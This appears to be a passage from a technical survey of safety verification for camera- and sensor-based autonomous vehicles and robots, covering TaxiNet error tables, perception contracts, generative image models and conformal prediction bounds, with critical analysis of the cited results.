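The guard improves accuracy modestly but more than halves the risk, because it happens to remove many of the errors that contribute most to that risk. But for an aircraft slightly right of the line, the share of correct position reports falls from 65.8% to 62.8%.

The calculated probability of an abort, which takes ten rejections in a row, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This figure is unreliable because the calculation assumes that successive pictures are independent, but pictures from the same place in the same light tend to fail together.

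### How wrong the table could be

The measured probabilities are uncertain because they come from a finite number of images. The crucial figure of 10.7% has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 9.3% to 12.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn such uncertainties into a confidence interval for the safety of the whole system, but the computation could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. The published code counts the starting position as a step, so four steps allow only three movements of the aircraft.

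Getting even that far required leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data, which treats a count of zero as a probability of zero. The network reported none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%. On a shorter run, including these transitions raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds but hardly changed the interval, so leaving them out probably matters little.

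Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the test images are independent samples of what the aircraft will see, and that conditions do not change. The model also draws a new report from the table at every step, which assumes that an error at one step does not affect the probability of an error at the next.

The hand calculation shows how much this matters. The dangerous sequence needs two wrong reports of a left heading, one when the aircraft points straight (30.4% of images) and one when it points right (10.7%). Suppose a misleading mark on the ground can cause both errors, and anything that causes the rarer error also causes the more common one. Once the first error has occurred, the chance of the second is 0.107/0.304, or 35%. Even if the position errors stay independent, the probability of a violation within two decisions rises from 0.0098 to about 0.03.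 Every entry in the table remains correct, so testing more single images would not reveal the difference. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, leaves abstractions that account for sequences of images to future work.

The classes are also coarse. The table counts a reported heading of 11 degrees as an error if the true heading is 12, but counts 11 degrees left as correct if the true heading is 11 degrees right. In the model, a second right turn always takes the aircraft past 35 degrees, although a real aircraft pointing 12 degrees right would have to turn another 23 degrees to reach that limit. Since a step has no stated duration, a probability of 1% in two decisions can't be converted into a risk per minute of taxiing. The numbers are better suited to comparing designs, such as the system with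 and without its guard, than to deciding whether an aircraft is safe enough.

### Bright and dark taxiways

In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu gave two answers to the question of what happens if the data are not representative. One was that the probabilities in the table could be left as unknowns and generated from an analysis of the closed loop rather than from test images. The other was that the analysis covers the average case, and "the system should be safe at least in this average case". This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a system that is safe on average may still be unsafe in some conditions.

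In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and only 53.87% of the dark ones, so the earlier figure of 70% was not accurate for either group. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointed straight, the network got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In dark images it got both right 499 times and reported a left heading 621 times, so it made this error more often than it answered correctly.

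They built a separate table for each kind of light, combining position and heading, and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one kind of light. The figures below are upper limits on the probability of a violation over two scenarios, assuming that the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| Light | Probability of a violation |
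|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by more than 40%. An operator with separate figures for each condition could, for example, use the system only in daylight, but one with only the single figure would have reason to scrap it.

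To chain scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by two sets of numbers: the probability of a violation from each starting state, and the probabilities of ending in each safe state. In their small example, a scenario that starts in state X ends in a violation with probability 0.2, in X with probability 0.6 and in Y with probability 0.2. From Y the probability of a violation is 0.1. Two such scenarios in a row, starting in X, have a violation probability of

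0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds to compute. After that, analyzing any sequence of bright and dark conditions takes only this kind of arithmetic.

A further rule applies when the sequence of scenarios isn't known in advance. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's likely position keeps the risk of every scenario below ε, and still holds after any scenario that ends without a violation. Then k scenarios in any order have a total risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% over ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the team found ε = 0.306, which gives at most 84% over five. The rule is sound, but its bounds are often much higher than the true risk, and the team advise caution about the absolute numbers because the models are so simplified.

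Separate tables partly fix the independence problem, since darkness now persists for 20 steps. Within a dark scenario, however, the model still draws each dark image independently of the last. The method also requires listing the conditions beforehand and collecting labelled images for each, so dusk, rain and low sun would all need separate tables.

### Intervals, and a check on new data

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each probability in the table with a confidence interval. The model checker assumes the worst values the intervals allow. A result might be that, with 95% confidence in the data, the robot reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 0.7. The intervals may be slightly too narrow for that claim. The published algorithm splits the 5% risk of error among the possible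 reports in one state, but not among the hundreds of states, so the chance that all the intervals are correct could be well below 95%.

Their treatment of coarse states is more careful than in the TaxiNet model. From each tile of the state space, their model allows every tile that the robot might reach, so coarse tiles weaken the guarantee without making it false. The effect can be enormous. In a simulated task in which an agent moves to a waypoint, tiles 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed success probability of 0.036, tiles of 0.75 gave 0.695, and tiles of 0.5 gave 0.9998. A low guarantee may therefore reflect the model and not the robot. (Elsewhere the same paper reports 0.69 to 0.84 for tiles of 0.5, so the settings must have differed.)

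The more original step is to check whether the old intervals still hold in a new environment. The engineers collect fresh data there, estimate how plausible each possible set of error rates is, and calculate the probability that the true rates lie inside the old intervals. In the waypoint task, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing had changed. It was zero when a constant sensor bias had cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less.

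That is a useful warning signal, though the experiment was an easy test. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether those environments fell outside the model. Operators are most likely to overlook such mild changes. The score is also a median over all states, so a camera that worked at a new airport except near the taxiway's edge could keep a high score while failing where failure matters. The team chose the median because the minimum is too sensitive to states with little data, but their theorem covers the most conservative version of the check.

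The method has not yet been shown to work on a demanding visual task. In the team's other example, a network estimates a toy car's position from an image, and the car has to climb a hill. The team report a guarantee of 0.9991 for two starting states, but in both the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed.

### Generating the images instead

Engineers can also keep the network in the analysis and replace only the camera. Arjomand Bigdeli, Mata and Bak point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) that there is no established mathematical description of the images a system might encounter in the real world. One substitute for the camera is exact geometry. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that calculates what a simple camera would see in an artificial scene made of triangles, but scenes with up to 800 triangle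 edges already took about an hour. The other substitute is a second neural network trained to produce the images.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a smaller taxiing network, which takes greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. They trained an image generator on 10,000 flight simulator pictures from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers for other variation, such as which part of a dashed centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough for existing proof tools.

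The team divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool calculated the range of steering commands that any generated image could cause, and used that range to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. The team proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight, comes close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof uses no probabilities and does not assume that errors are independent, because it allows any generated image at every step.

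The guarantee holds only for generated images. It also depends on choices about the generator, which produced strange images at the extremes of its random inputs until the team narrowed their range from ±1 to ±0.8. To check the generator, the team measured how far each training picture was from the nearest image it could produce. This shows whether the generator covers the pictures it learned from, but not whether it covers rain or darkness, which the team leaves to future work. Even when two images differ little in their pixels, the taxiing network may react to them differently.

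In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object to the random inputs because they have no physical meaning. Engineers therefore have to set wide limits on them, and the proof covers many images that no camera would take. Their own stand-in, a "world model", produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. On four simulated tasks, including a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle, this narrowed the calculated range of outcomes by a factor of 1.9 to 69.

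Part of that gain comes from leaving out variation in how the same state can look. In simple simulations the state nearly determines the picture, so using one image per state loses little. On a taxiway, the same position looks different at noon and at dusk, and a model with one image per state can't represent that difference unless the state includes lighting. The training method also ties the world model to one controller, so a new controller would need a new check and perhaps a new model. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold for the simulated loop, not the real system, and that large changes in lighting may cause trouble.

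Both a table and a generator need validating as stand-ins for a camera. The table is easier to validate because a tester can check each entry by counting. For example, of the next thousand pictures taken while the aircraft is heading right, the network should report about 107 as left. No comparable count establishes that a generator can produce every picture that matters. However, a generator allows a proof about the network itself, and it covers sequences of errors that the table treats as independent.

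### Letting the network report anything

Păsăreanu's talk also describes an analysis of TaxiNet that does not use the data. The team assumed the network could report anything, and a tool worked out which reports keep the aircraft safe in each state. Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and points right. Three reports are then safe: the true one, "centre, pointing right" and "right of the line, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left, so the two wrong reports cause no harm.

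These conditions hold in any light because they do not depend on a collection of images. The difficulty is getting the network to meet them. In the measured tables, which use slightly different classes, TaxiNet gives some other report about 24% of the time in that state. A proof that assumes the conditions would be valid but would not apply to this network.

The team therefore propose checking the conditions while the aircraft moves, and switching to a fail-safe state when the network violates them. A monitor cannot see the aircraft's true state, so they rewrote the conditions to depend only on the sequence of reports from the network. This works in the model because the controller and the aircraft follow fixed rules, so the starting position and the reports together determine where the aircraft is. A real aircraft that skids on a wet taxiway would no longer be where those rules predict,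 and the monitor could then approve a report that sends it off the edge.

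## Lane-keeping and crop-row robots: how much perception error the controller can tolerate

In the last TaxiNet analysis, the team worked out which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe before looking at the network's actual outputs. A group at the University of Illinois has developed this approach for robots whose position and heading vary continuously. They use the controller and the vehicle's motion to derive the perception errors that would still keep the robot in a safe region, and record these as a perception contract. They then check whether the network's errors stay within the contract.

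Like the TaxiNet team, they treat the camera and the network as one component. Hsieh (2023) gives a good reason for this in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. There are about 10<sup>362,000</sup> possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, but the combined component outputs only a position, which engineers can compare with the true one.

### An invariant and the errors it allows

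The method starts from an invariant, which the inspection rover's contracts lacked. The invariant here is a set of safe states that includes the robot's starting state. No step from a state in the set leads outside it, so the robot stays safe however many steps it takes.

Suppose a robot follows a painted line and must stay within 1 metre of it. Its true offset is x metres, positive to the right, and the camera reports x + e, where e is the perception error. At each step the controller moves the robot back by half the reported offset, so the next offset is

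x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

The invariant is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. With perfect perception the offset halves at every step, so the invariant holds. With an error, it holds after the next step exactly when |0.5x − 0.5e| ≤ 1, or

|x − e| ≤ 2

This inequality is the perception contract. It gives a different range of tolerated errors for each position:

| True offset x | Tolerated error e | Tolerated report x + e |
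|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 3 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

When the robot is on the line, the controller can tolerate a position error of 2 metres in either direction. When the robot is at the right-hand edge, the controller can tolerate a report that puts it 3 metres too far right, but not one that puts it more than 1 metre too far left. If the camera reports that the robot is left of the line, the controller steers it right, over the edge.

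An average accuracy score does not show this difference. A network that always exaggerates the distance from the line by 1.5 metres never breaks the contract. Another network might be exact everywhere except at the right-hand edge, where it reports −0.2. Its average error could be a few millimetres, but the robot's next offset would be 1.1 metres.

The contract also does not assume that the network's errors are independent, an assumption that weakened the error tables for the taxiing aircraft. The robot stays safe even if the network makes the same tolerated error many times in a row.

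However, the tolerated errors depend on which invariant the engineers choose. If they require that the offset never grows, so that |0.5x − 0.5e| ≤ |x|, the tolerated range at x = 1 is still −1 to 3. At x = 0.1 it shrinks to −0.1 to 0.3, and on the line itself the robot tolerates no error. No camera could meet that contract, although the robot is in no danger there. Engineers can relax the rule by letting the offset grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the robot on the line tolerates errors of up to 0.4 metres either way.

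### Fitting a safe circle around the network's reports

In the group's first version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in an image, and other software then computes the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre. A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, uses both to compute a steering angle.

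The team divided the positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and the headings within 15 degrees into cells. For each cell they did the following:

1. They ran the perception software on simulated images, with three types of road and two kinds of light, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the typical report from the true state. This captures any systematic bias.
2. A solver found the report closest to the typical one that would break the invariant. They drew a circle around the typical report, just small enough to exclude it.
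3. CBMC, a model checker for C programs, checked the controller's code with every report inside the circle. This matters because the code computes the steering angle with a different function from the one in the equations, to avoid dividing by zero.
4. They counted how many reports from test images fell inside the circle.

In some cells, over 90% did. With at least 300 images per cell, the team is 90% confident that a cell's true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. The share depends on how they sampled the images, so they warn against reading it as a probability of safety.

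The worst scores were for cars in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The invariant required the car's combined error in distance and heading never to grow, which leaves no tolerance there, as in the line-following example. A preprint of this work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), compared three ways of measuring the combined error. The low scores formed a diagonal band with one measure, a band along the lane's centre with another and a small spot with the third, although the network was the same. An engineer who saw only one of these maps might try to retrain the network when the problem was the choice of invariant.

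### Learning a contract of any shape

A circle allows equal errors in all directions, which wastes much of the tolerance at the edge of the lane. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore let the contract take an irregular shape. For the line-following robot, one inequality describes every tolerated error, but for a real car there may be no simple formula. Their program, Perceptor, looks for a simpler contract that allows only tolerated errors and includes all the harmless reports in the data. It works like this:

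1. The engineers supply an invariant that proves the controller safe with perfect perception.
2. They run the network on images taken from known states, which gives pairs of true and reported states. A solver labels a pair positive if the controller, acting on the report, preserves the invariant, and negative otherwise.
3. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that separates the positive pairs from the negative ones without a mistake. Each branch compares a sum or difference of true and reported values with a number.
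4. The solver searches for a counterexample, a pair that the tree allows but that would break the invariant.
5. If the solver finds one, Perceptor adds it to the negative pairs and builds a new tree. Otherwise the tree becomes the contract.

For a true state s and a report r, step 4 tests whether this always holds:

contract(s, r) ∧ invariant(s) ∧ the controller acts on r ⇒ invariant(next state)

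One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Let a be the error in distance, in metres, and b the error in heading, in radians, both positive if they make the car steer further left. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract requires only that b is below 0.132, or about 7.6 degrees. If a + b is larger, it must stay below 0.415 and meet a further condition. The contract doesn't limit errors that steer the car back towards the centre, because the car can't cross the lane in one step.

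Astorga and colleagues tested Perceptor on the same car and on an agricultural robot that drives between rows of crops. The figures below are for the relaxed invariant and the more detailed of two kinds of contract.

| | Lane-tracking car | Crop-row robot |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LaneNet | ResNet-18 |
| Speed | 2.5 to 3 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Safety limits | 2 m from the lane's centre | 38 cm from the row's centre, 30 degrees |
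| Training images | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Regions where every report was harmless | 30 | 14 |
| Regions with some harmful reports | 10 | 11 |
| Regions with a contract | All 40 | All 25 |

Fixing the car's speed at 2.8 m/s should make the problem easier, but Perceptor found contracts for only 33 of the 40 regions in this case. (According to the paper's text, it found them for all 30 harmless regions, but the table lists 26.) The earlier method took about 5 seconds per region to compute its circles, while Perceptor took more than 90. But in regions with both harmless and harmful training reports, the circles covered on average only about half of the harmless ones, and Perceptor's contracts covered practically all of them.

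The team then recorded 800 simulated drives of the car and 400 of the robot. The car's contracts correctly separated harmless reports from harmful ones 99.89% of the time in the harmless regions and 88.57% in the others. A valid contract rejects every harmful report by construction, so its only mistakes are rejecting harmless ones. These scores don't measure how often the network broke its contract.

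### How much the car's contracts prove

Astorga and colleagues set the threshold ρ to 1, which relaxes the rule for most of the positions they studied, not only near the centre of the lane as they say. This is because they measure the car's error as √(d² + ψ²), with the distance d in metres and the heading ψ in radians, and their images reach only 1.2 metres from the centre.

Half of the 40 regions lie within 60 cm of the centre. No report from the network can break the invariant in those regions, so the network satisfies the contract there whatever it reports. For example, a car might be 60 cm from the centre, pointing 15 degrees outwards and travelling at 3 m/s. If the controller steers outwards as hard as it can for one 0.05-second step, the car ends up 71 cm from the centre, pointing about 18 degrees outwards. Its error is then 0.78, still below 1.

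That is acceptable in principle, because an invariant only has to stop the car from leaving the safe region. But it means that all ten regions with harmful reports are among the outer twenty. So in half of the regions where the contract can constrain the network at all, the network sometimes fails. Astorga and colleagues say that the car is not safe with this network, because LaneNet often fails when the car is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, and the controller then steers it off the road.

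Their theorem says that the car is safe if the network meets the contract in every state the car reaches. It could still apply to a car that starts in a region where the network meets the contract and never enters one where it doesn't, but nobody has proved that the car stays out of those regions. The invariant also includes states that have no contract. For example, a car on the centre line pointing 57 degrees away from straight ahead has an error of only 1, but the contracts stop at 15 degrees.

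The proof about the controller has a smaller gap. Perceptor's solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns a counterexample that a second solver shows to be false. If the first solver returns only false counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract, though the researchers acknowledge that this does not fully prove it. More powerful tools could close this gap, but the proof would still depend on equations of motion for a straight lane and a car that does not skid.

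### Landing an aircraft, and the conditions in which the contract holds

The range of roads and light was fixed in advance for the car, but in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) also work out in which conditions a contract can hold. They study a simulated aircraft that descends to the runway along a 3-degree slope from 2.3 km away. A network finds fixed points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position.

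Their contract requires every report to lie within a certain distance of a predicted value, and this distance can vary with the aircraft's state. It also uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be. The function's value must keep falling until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its intended path, whichever of the allowed reports the controller receives.

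The algorithm starts with the full range of environmental conditions and fits the contract's first condition to sampled images. If the second condition then fails, the algorithm removes some of the environmental conditions, keeping those around one in which the system is known to work, and fits a tighter contract. It ends with a contract and the set of environmental conditions to which it applies, called the operating design domain. Li and colleagues found a contract and its domain for simulated images with varying light, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

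The second condition guarantees a correction too slow to be useful. It requires the Lyapunov function, which is half the squared position error plus a term for orientation, to fall by at least 0.001 per second. For an aircraft 5 metres off its path, the function starts at 12.5 and has to fall to 6.48. At the guaranteed rate that would take 100 minutes, but the approach lasts under four minutes. The real aircraft presumably corrects itself much faster, but the contract does not guarantee it.

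An earlier version of the method doesn't have this problem, because it requires the aircraft to be inside a specified region at each moment of the approach. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) present this version in *Refining Perception Contracts*. They compute a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in at a given time if all the reports meet the contract, and check that it lies inside the required region.

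The map of acceptable light conditions is irregular. The algorithm excluded most conditions with background light below 0.6, on a scale where 1.0 is normal. It kept a patch between 0.4 and 0.6 where the sun, at 14 to 23 degrees, made up for the dim background light. It excluded another patch with the sun at the same angle and nearly normal background light, because glare hid the runway markings from the network. A simple rule like "land only in normal light" would have been wrong about both patches. The aircraft left the required region in eight of ten simulated approaches under excluded conditions.

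### What the samples can support

By definition, every report must comply with the contract, but the algorithm only fits the contract to a target share of the samples, which was 90% in the 2023 study. The fitted contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 samples, so Li and colleagues conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 90%. Strictly, that calculation applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, and Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same samples. This probably makes little difference with so many samples.

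The team also simulated 30 approaches under accepted conditions. About 98.6% of the reports complied with the contract, but an average flight had about 14 that did not, so the proof did not apply to a typical flight. All 30 aircraft stayed inside the required region, though one left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if every report had complied. The evidence that the aircraft lands safely is therefore the 30 successes, which on their own support 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such flights would fail.

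More samples would raise the confidence but would not give a proof, and the independence problem returns whenever compliance is imperfect. As with TaxiNet, the figures also hold only if the images in service resemble the samples. All these tests were run in simulation.

### Correcting the reports while the robot drives

A working robot can't check a contract that mentions its true state, but it can use the contract in reverse to find the set of true states that could have produced a given report. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn such sets from data so that they contain the true state with high probability.

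Miao, Darir and Mitra (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, September 2026) used the same idea to correct the reports. Their system finds the states that could have produced a report, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the report that perfect perception would produce in that state. For example, if the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23, the controller acts as if it were 14.

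They tested this on a simulated car keeping its lane behind another vehicle, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks' uncorrected outputs, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the drives took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car was not braking constantly.

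Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states that lay outside the computed set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. But the results also differ sharply between controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

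All three used the same learned model to compute the sets. The true state probably lay outside the set at times in the successful drives too, and some controllers probably recovered from this better than others.

The team prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and if the measure of risk ranks states so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking meets the second condition, because braking hard enough for a car 14 metres ahead is also enough for one at 20 metres. Steering does not meet it, because a car at the left edge of its lane must steer right, and the same action would push a car near the right edge out of the lane. When fog leaves it unclear which side of the lane the car is on, choosing the riskiest state can therefore produce the wrong correction, even if the set contains the true state.

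## A model racing car: bounding perception error from recorded runs

A perception contract starts from the errors that a controller can tolerate. Engineers can also work in the other direction, by measuring the errors a network makes and calculating where they could take the robot. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do this for a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that uses a laser scanner to steer round a corner. They write the network's output as

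y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state of the car, g(x) is what the network should report, such as the distance from a reference path, and v is the perception error. The sensor, the surroundings and the network affect the rest of the loop only through v. Engineers know the controller and assume equations for the car's motion, so a bound on v is enough to compute a reachable set for each step. If none of these sets touches a wall, the car stays clear of the walls for as long as the bound holds.

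The line-following robot shows how much the size of the bound matters. At each step its offset x becomes 0.5x − 0.5e, where e is the perception error. Suppose the robot starts within 40 cm of the line. If e never exceeds 20 cm, the offset is at most 30 cm after one step and 25 cm after two, and this maximum keeps shrinking towards 20 cm. If e can reach 60 cm, the maximum offset grows to 50 cm, then 55 cm, and approaches 60 cm.

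### A bound from 1,500 runs

Geng and colleagues obtain their bounds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a collection of past errors into a limit for the next one. In its simplest form, engineers give each recorded run a score, here the largest perception error during the run, and sort the N scores from smallest to largest. If they accept a probability α that a new run exceeds the bound, they choose the score at position

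⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,500 scores and α = 0.05, the position is 1,501 × 0.95 = 1,425.95, which rounds up to 1,426. The bound is therefore the 1,426th smallest score, and a new run stays within it with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof works by ranking the new run's score together with the 1,500 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places. The probability that it takes one of the first 1,426 is therefore 1,426/1,501, or just over 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

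The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but scores from successive frames of one run are not. As with the taxiing aircraft, errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, and frames near the corner are harder than frames in the straight hallway. The racing car also combines each scan with earlier ones in a particle filter, which tracks 2,000 guesses about the car's position, so an old error can influence later estimates.

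Scoring whole runs solves this problem, because a run's score reflects any streak of bad frames. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses whole runs for the same reason. Engineers could instead set a separate bound for each step and divide the 5% among the steps. Over 90 steps, each would get about 0.06%, and they would need at least 1,799 runs for the formula to give a finite bound.

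### A different bound for each region

If the errors vary a lot, a single bound for the whole run is looser than necessary in places. The racing car's network makes most of its large errors near the corner, and one bound would allow for errors of that size in the straight hallway too.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) describes one remedy, which gives each time step its own weight so that the bound is wide only when errors tend to be large. But two cars can reach the same corner at different times, so Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and set a bound for each. They first tried this on a simpler problem in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025). For the line-following robot, suppose errors reach 60 cm only when it is more than half a metre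 from the line, and otherwise stay below 20 cm. With regional bounds, the calculation shows that the robot never enters the outer region, so the larger error never occurs.

A run's score in a region is the largest error recorded there during that run. The engineers divide the 5% among the regions, because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With seven regions and equal shares, each region gets about 0.7%. If all 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth largest score, whereas a single bound for the whole run would be the 75th largest. Using regions therefore helps only when errors differ enough between them to outweigh the effect of choosing a higher-ranked score.

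The team used a genetic algorithm to choose the regions. It starts with 1,000 random ways of cutting the state space into boxes. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and combines and alters these to make new candidates. Candidates rank higher if their bounds are small in places that the car visits often and early in a run, since early uncertainty has more time to grow. The algorithm can also give some regions a larger share of the 5%. The team used one set of runs to choose the regions and another to set the bounds. Otherwise, the algorithm could pick regions in which the recorded errors happened to be small, and the counting argument would no longer apply.

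*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that use a camera to follow a leader. Its regional error bounds are wider when the leader is near the edge of the camera's view, but on average they are much smaller than a single bound set for the hardest cases.

### When the reachable set splits

The team's reachability tool, Verisig, has to track every state the car could reach under any error the bounds allow. When a set of reachable states crosses the border between two regions, different bounds apply on each side, so Verisig tracks each part as a separate branch.

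The racing car's controller creates many more branches. It always steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the sum of the estimated heading and distance errors. Whenever that sum could have either sign, Verisig has to follow both turns, so the number of branches can double at every step.

Geng and colleagues therefore set a maximum. When there are too many branches, the tool groups those whose centres lie close together and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. This cannot hide a dangerous state, but it adds states that the car could never reach. The effect on the racing car was as follows:

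| Maximum number of branches | Verified distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

Allowing more than 100 branches did not increase the verified distance. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before the number of branches has grown very large.

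### Mountain Car and the racing car

The first experiment uses Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One network estimates the car's position from an image. A second network, small enough for Verisig to analyse directly, chooses the thrust. The team recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

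The researchers trained the network on images without blur, then blurred the images in all these runs. They describe this as a test under changed conditions, but the bounds also come from blurred runs. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network that performs badly on unfamiliar images, provided the recorded runs contain such images.

In the second experiment, the racing car starts somewhere in a 0.2 by 1 metre box and drives for 50 steps, or five seconds. A network uses 21 laser distances to estimate the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path. The team again generated 4,000 runs, using 1,000 for the regions, 1,000 for the bounds and 2,000 for the test. The table compares results from both experiments with those of the time-based method. Coverage is the share of test runs in which the perception error stayed within its bounds throughout.

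| | Regional bounds | Time-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: coverage | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: verified distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.479 m² |
| Racing car: coverage | 97.5% | 94.7% |
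| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 198 hours |

For Mountain Car, seven regions made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. With two regions, the sets were much larger than those of the time-based method. The difference in coverage is small enough to be due to chance, since both methods aim for 95% and the test had 2,000 runs. The published description mentions 200 starting intervals of width 0.0001, which would cover only a fifth of the stated starting range, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

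The racing car gains about a centimetre of clearance, and another time-based setting came within 1% of the best total area. Geng and colleagues attribute the high coverage to adding up the regions' risks, which overstates the total risk if the same runs exceed several bounds. They take this as a sign that tighter bounds are possible.

A distance of 20.95 cm may also be less safe than it sounds. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, developed the equations of motion that the newer work uses and required their car to stay at least 30 cm from the walls. If both teams measured from the same point on the car, the newer result would fail that requirement.

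### What the 95% covers

The racing car is guaranteed, with a probability of at least 95%, to stay inside the computed sets for all five seconds of a new run. This applies only if the new run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones, with the same network and controller, the same way of choosing the starting position, and surroundings that cause the same kinds of error. The car must also move as the equations predict, without its tyres slipping. If it skids, it can leave the computed sets even when every perception error is within its bound, and the 5% does not include this risk.

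Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, provide a useful way to describe the gap between such a result and a real car. They reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, and collected 423 assumptions. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and its recorded data, while an operational guarantee is a property of the real machine in its surroundings. The assumptions connect the two:

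abstract guarantee ∧ assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee

One of their examples is the assumption of "no distribution shift", that the data the machine meets in use has the same distribution as the recordings. Safety was the most common type of guarantee in the papers, but only 8.5% of the reviewers' labels for assumptions concerned sensing and perception. Geng and colleagues are unusually explicit by this standard, because they state their error bound as an assumption about perception that engineers can test.

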